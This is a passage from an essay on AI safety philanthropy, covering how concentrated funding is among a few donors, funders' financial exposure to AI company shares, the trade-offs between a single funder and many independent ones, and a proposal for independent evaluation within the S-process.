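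Even 3 may be too high. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that Coefficient Giving also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, and some of the money that other funders distribute is Moskovitz's. Funders also depend on the same industry for their wealth. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked the next wave of money to the share listings of two AI companies. If AI shares crashed, funders with different opinions could all cut their grants at once. A commenter on Chen's questions thought this might not matter, because AI safety funding would be worth much less in such a world. The cuts would still hurt organisations that had just doubled their staff.

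These are good reasons to want independent funders, including some whose money doesn't come from technology. Independent funders can also support work that a dominant funder avoids for reasons of its own, as other donors did when Good Ventures did not fund work on digital minds. An organisation is safer with several sources of income if it might need to criticise a large donor's views or the companies the donor has invested in.

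A single well-informed funder has advantages too. It knows its own unpublished commitments, so it can't accidentally fill the same gap twice, and it can leave one niche to fund another without negotiating. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026) says that grantmakers are in a unique position to see the field as a whole. Grantmakers are also scarce. If the 30 to 60 people in Hazell's estimate were split among a dozen funders, each funder would have three to five, too few to know every niche well. A large funder could preserve some variety by employing specialists who disagree and giving each one a budget, but a change of mind at the top could still affect all their budgets.

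New donors don't necessarily add variety either. thezvi expects many people with newly valuable AI shares to give their money to cautious regranting organisations that make correlated mistakes. Ten new donors would add a lot of money but few new opinions if they all hired advisers from the same small circle.

Funders could tell each other how much they plan to put into a niche, while their evaluators judge the projects before hearing what anyone else thinks. The evaluators could then compare evidence, which helps them catch errors as long as they gathered it independently. In the S-process, evaluators already draw curves and revise them after discussion. The fund could save both versions and check a few years later which better predicted the grants' results, to learn whether the discussions correct mistakes or spread them.
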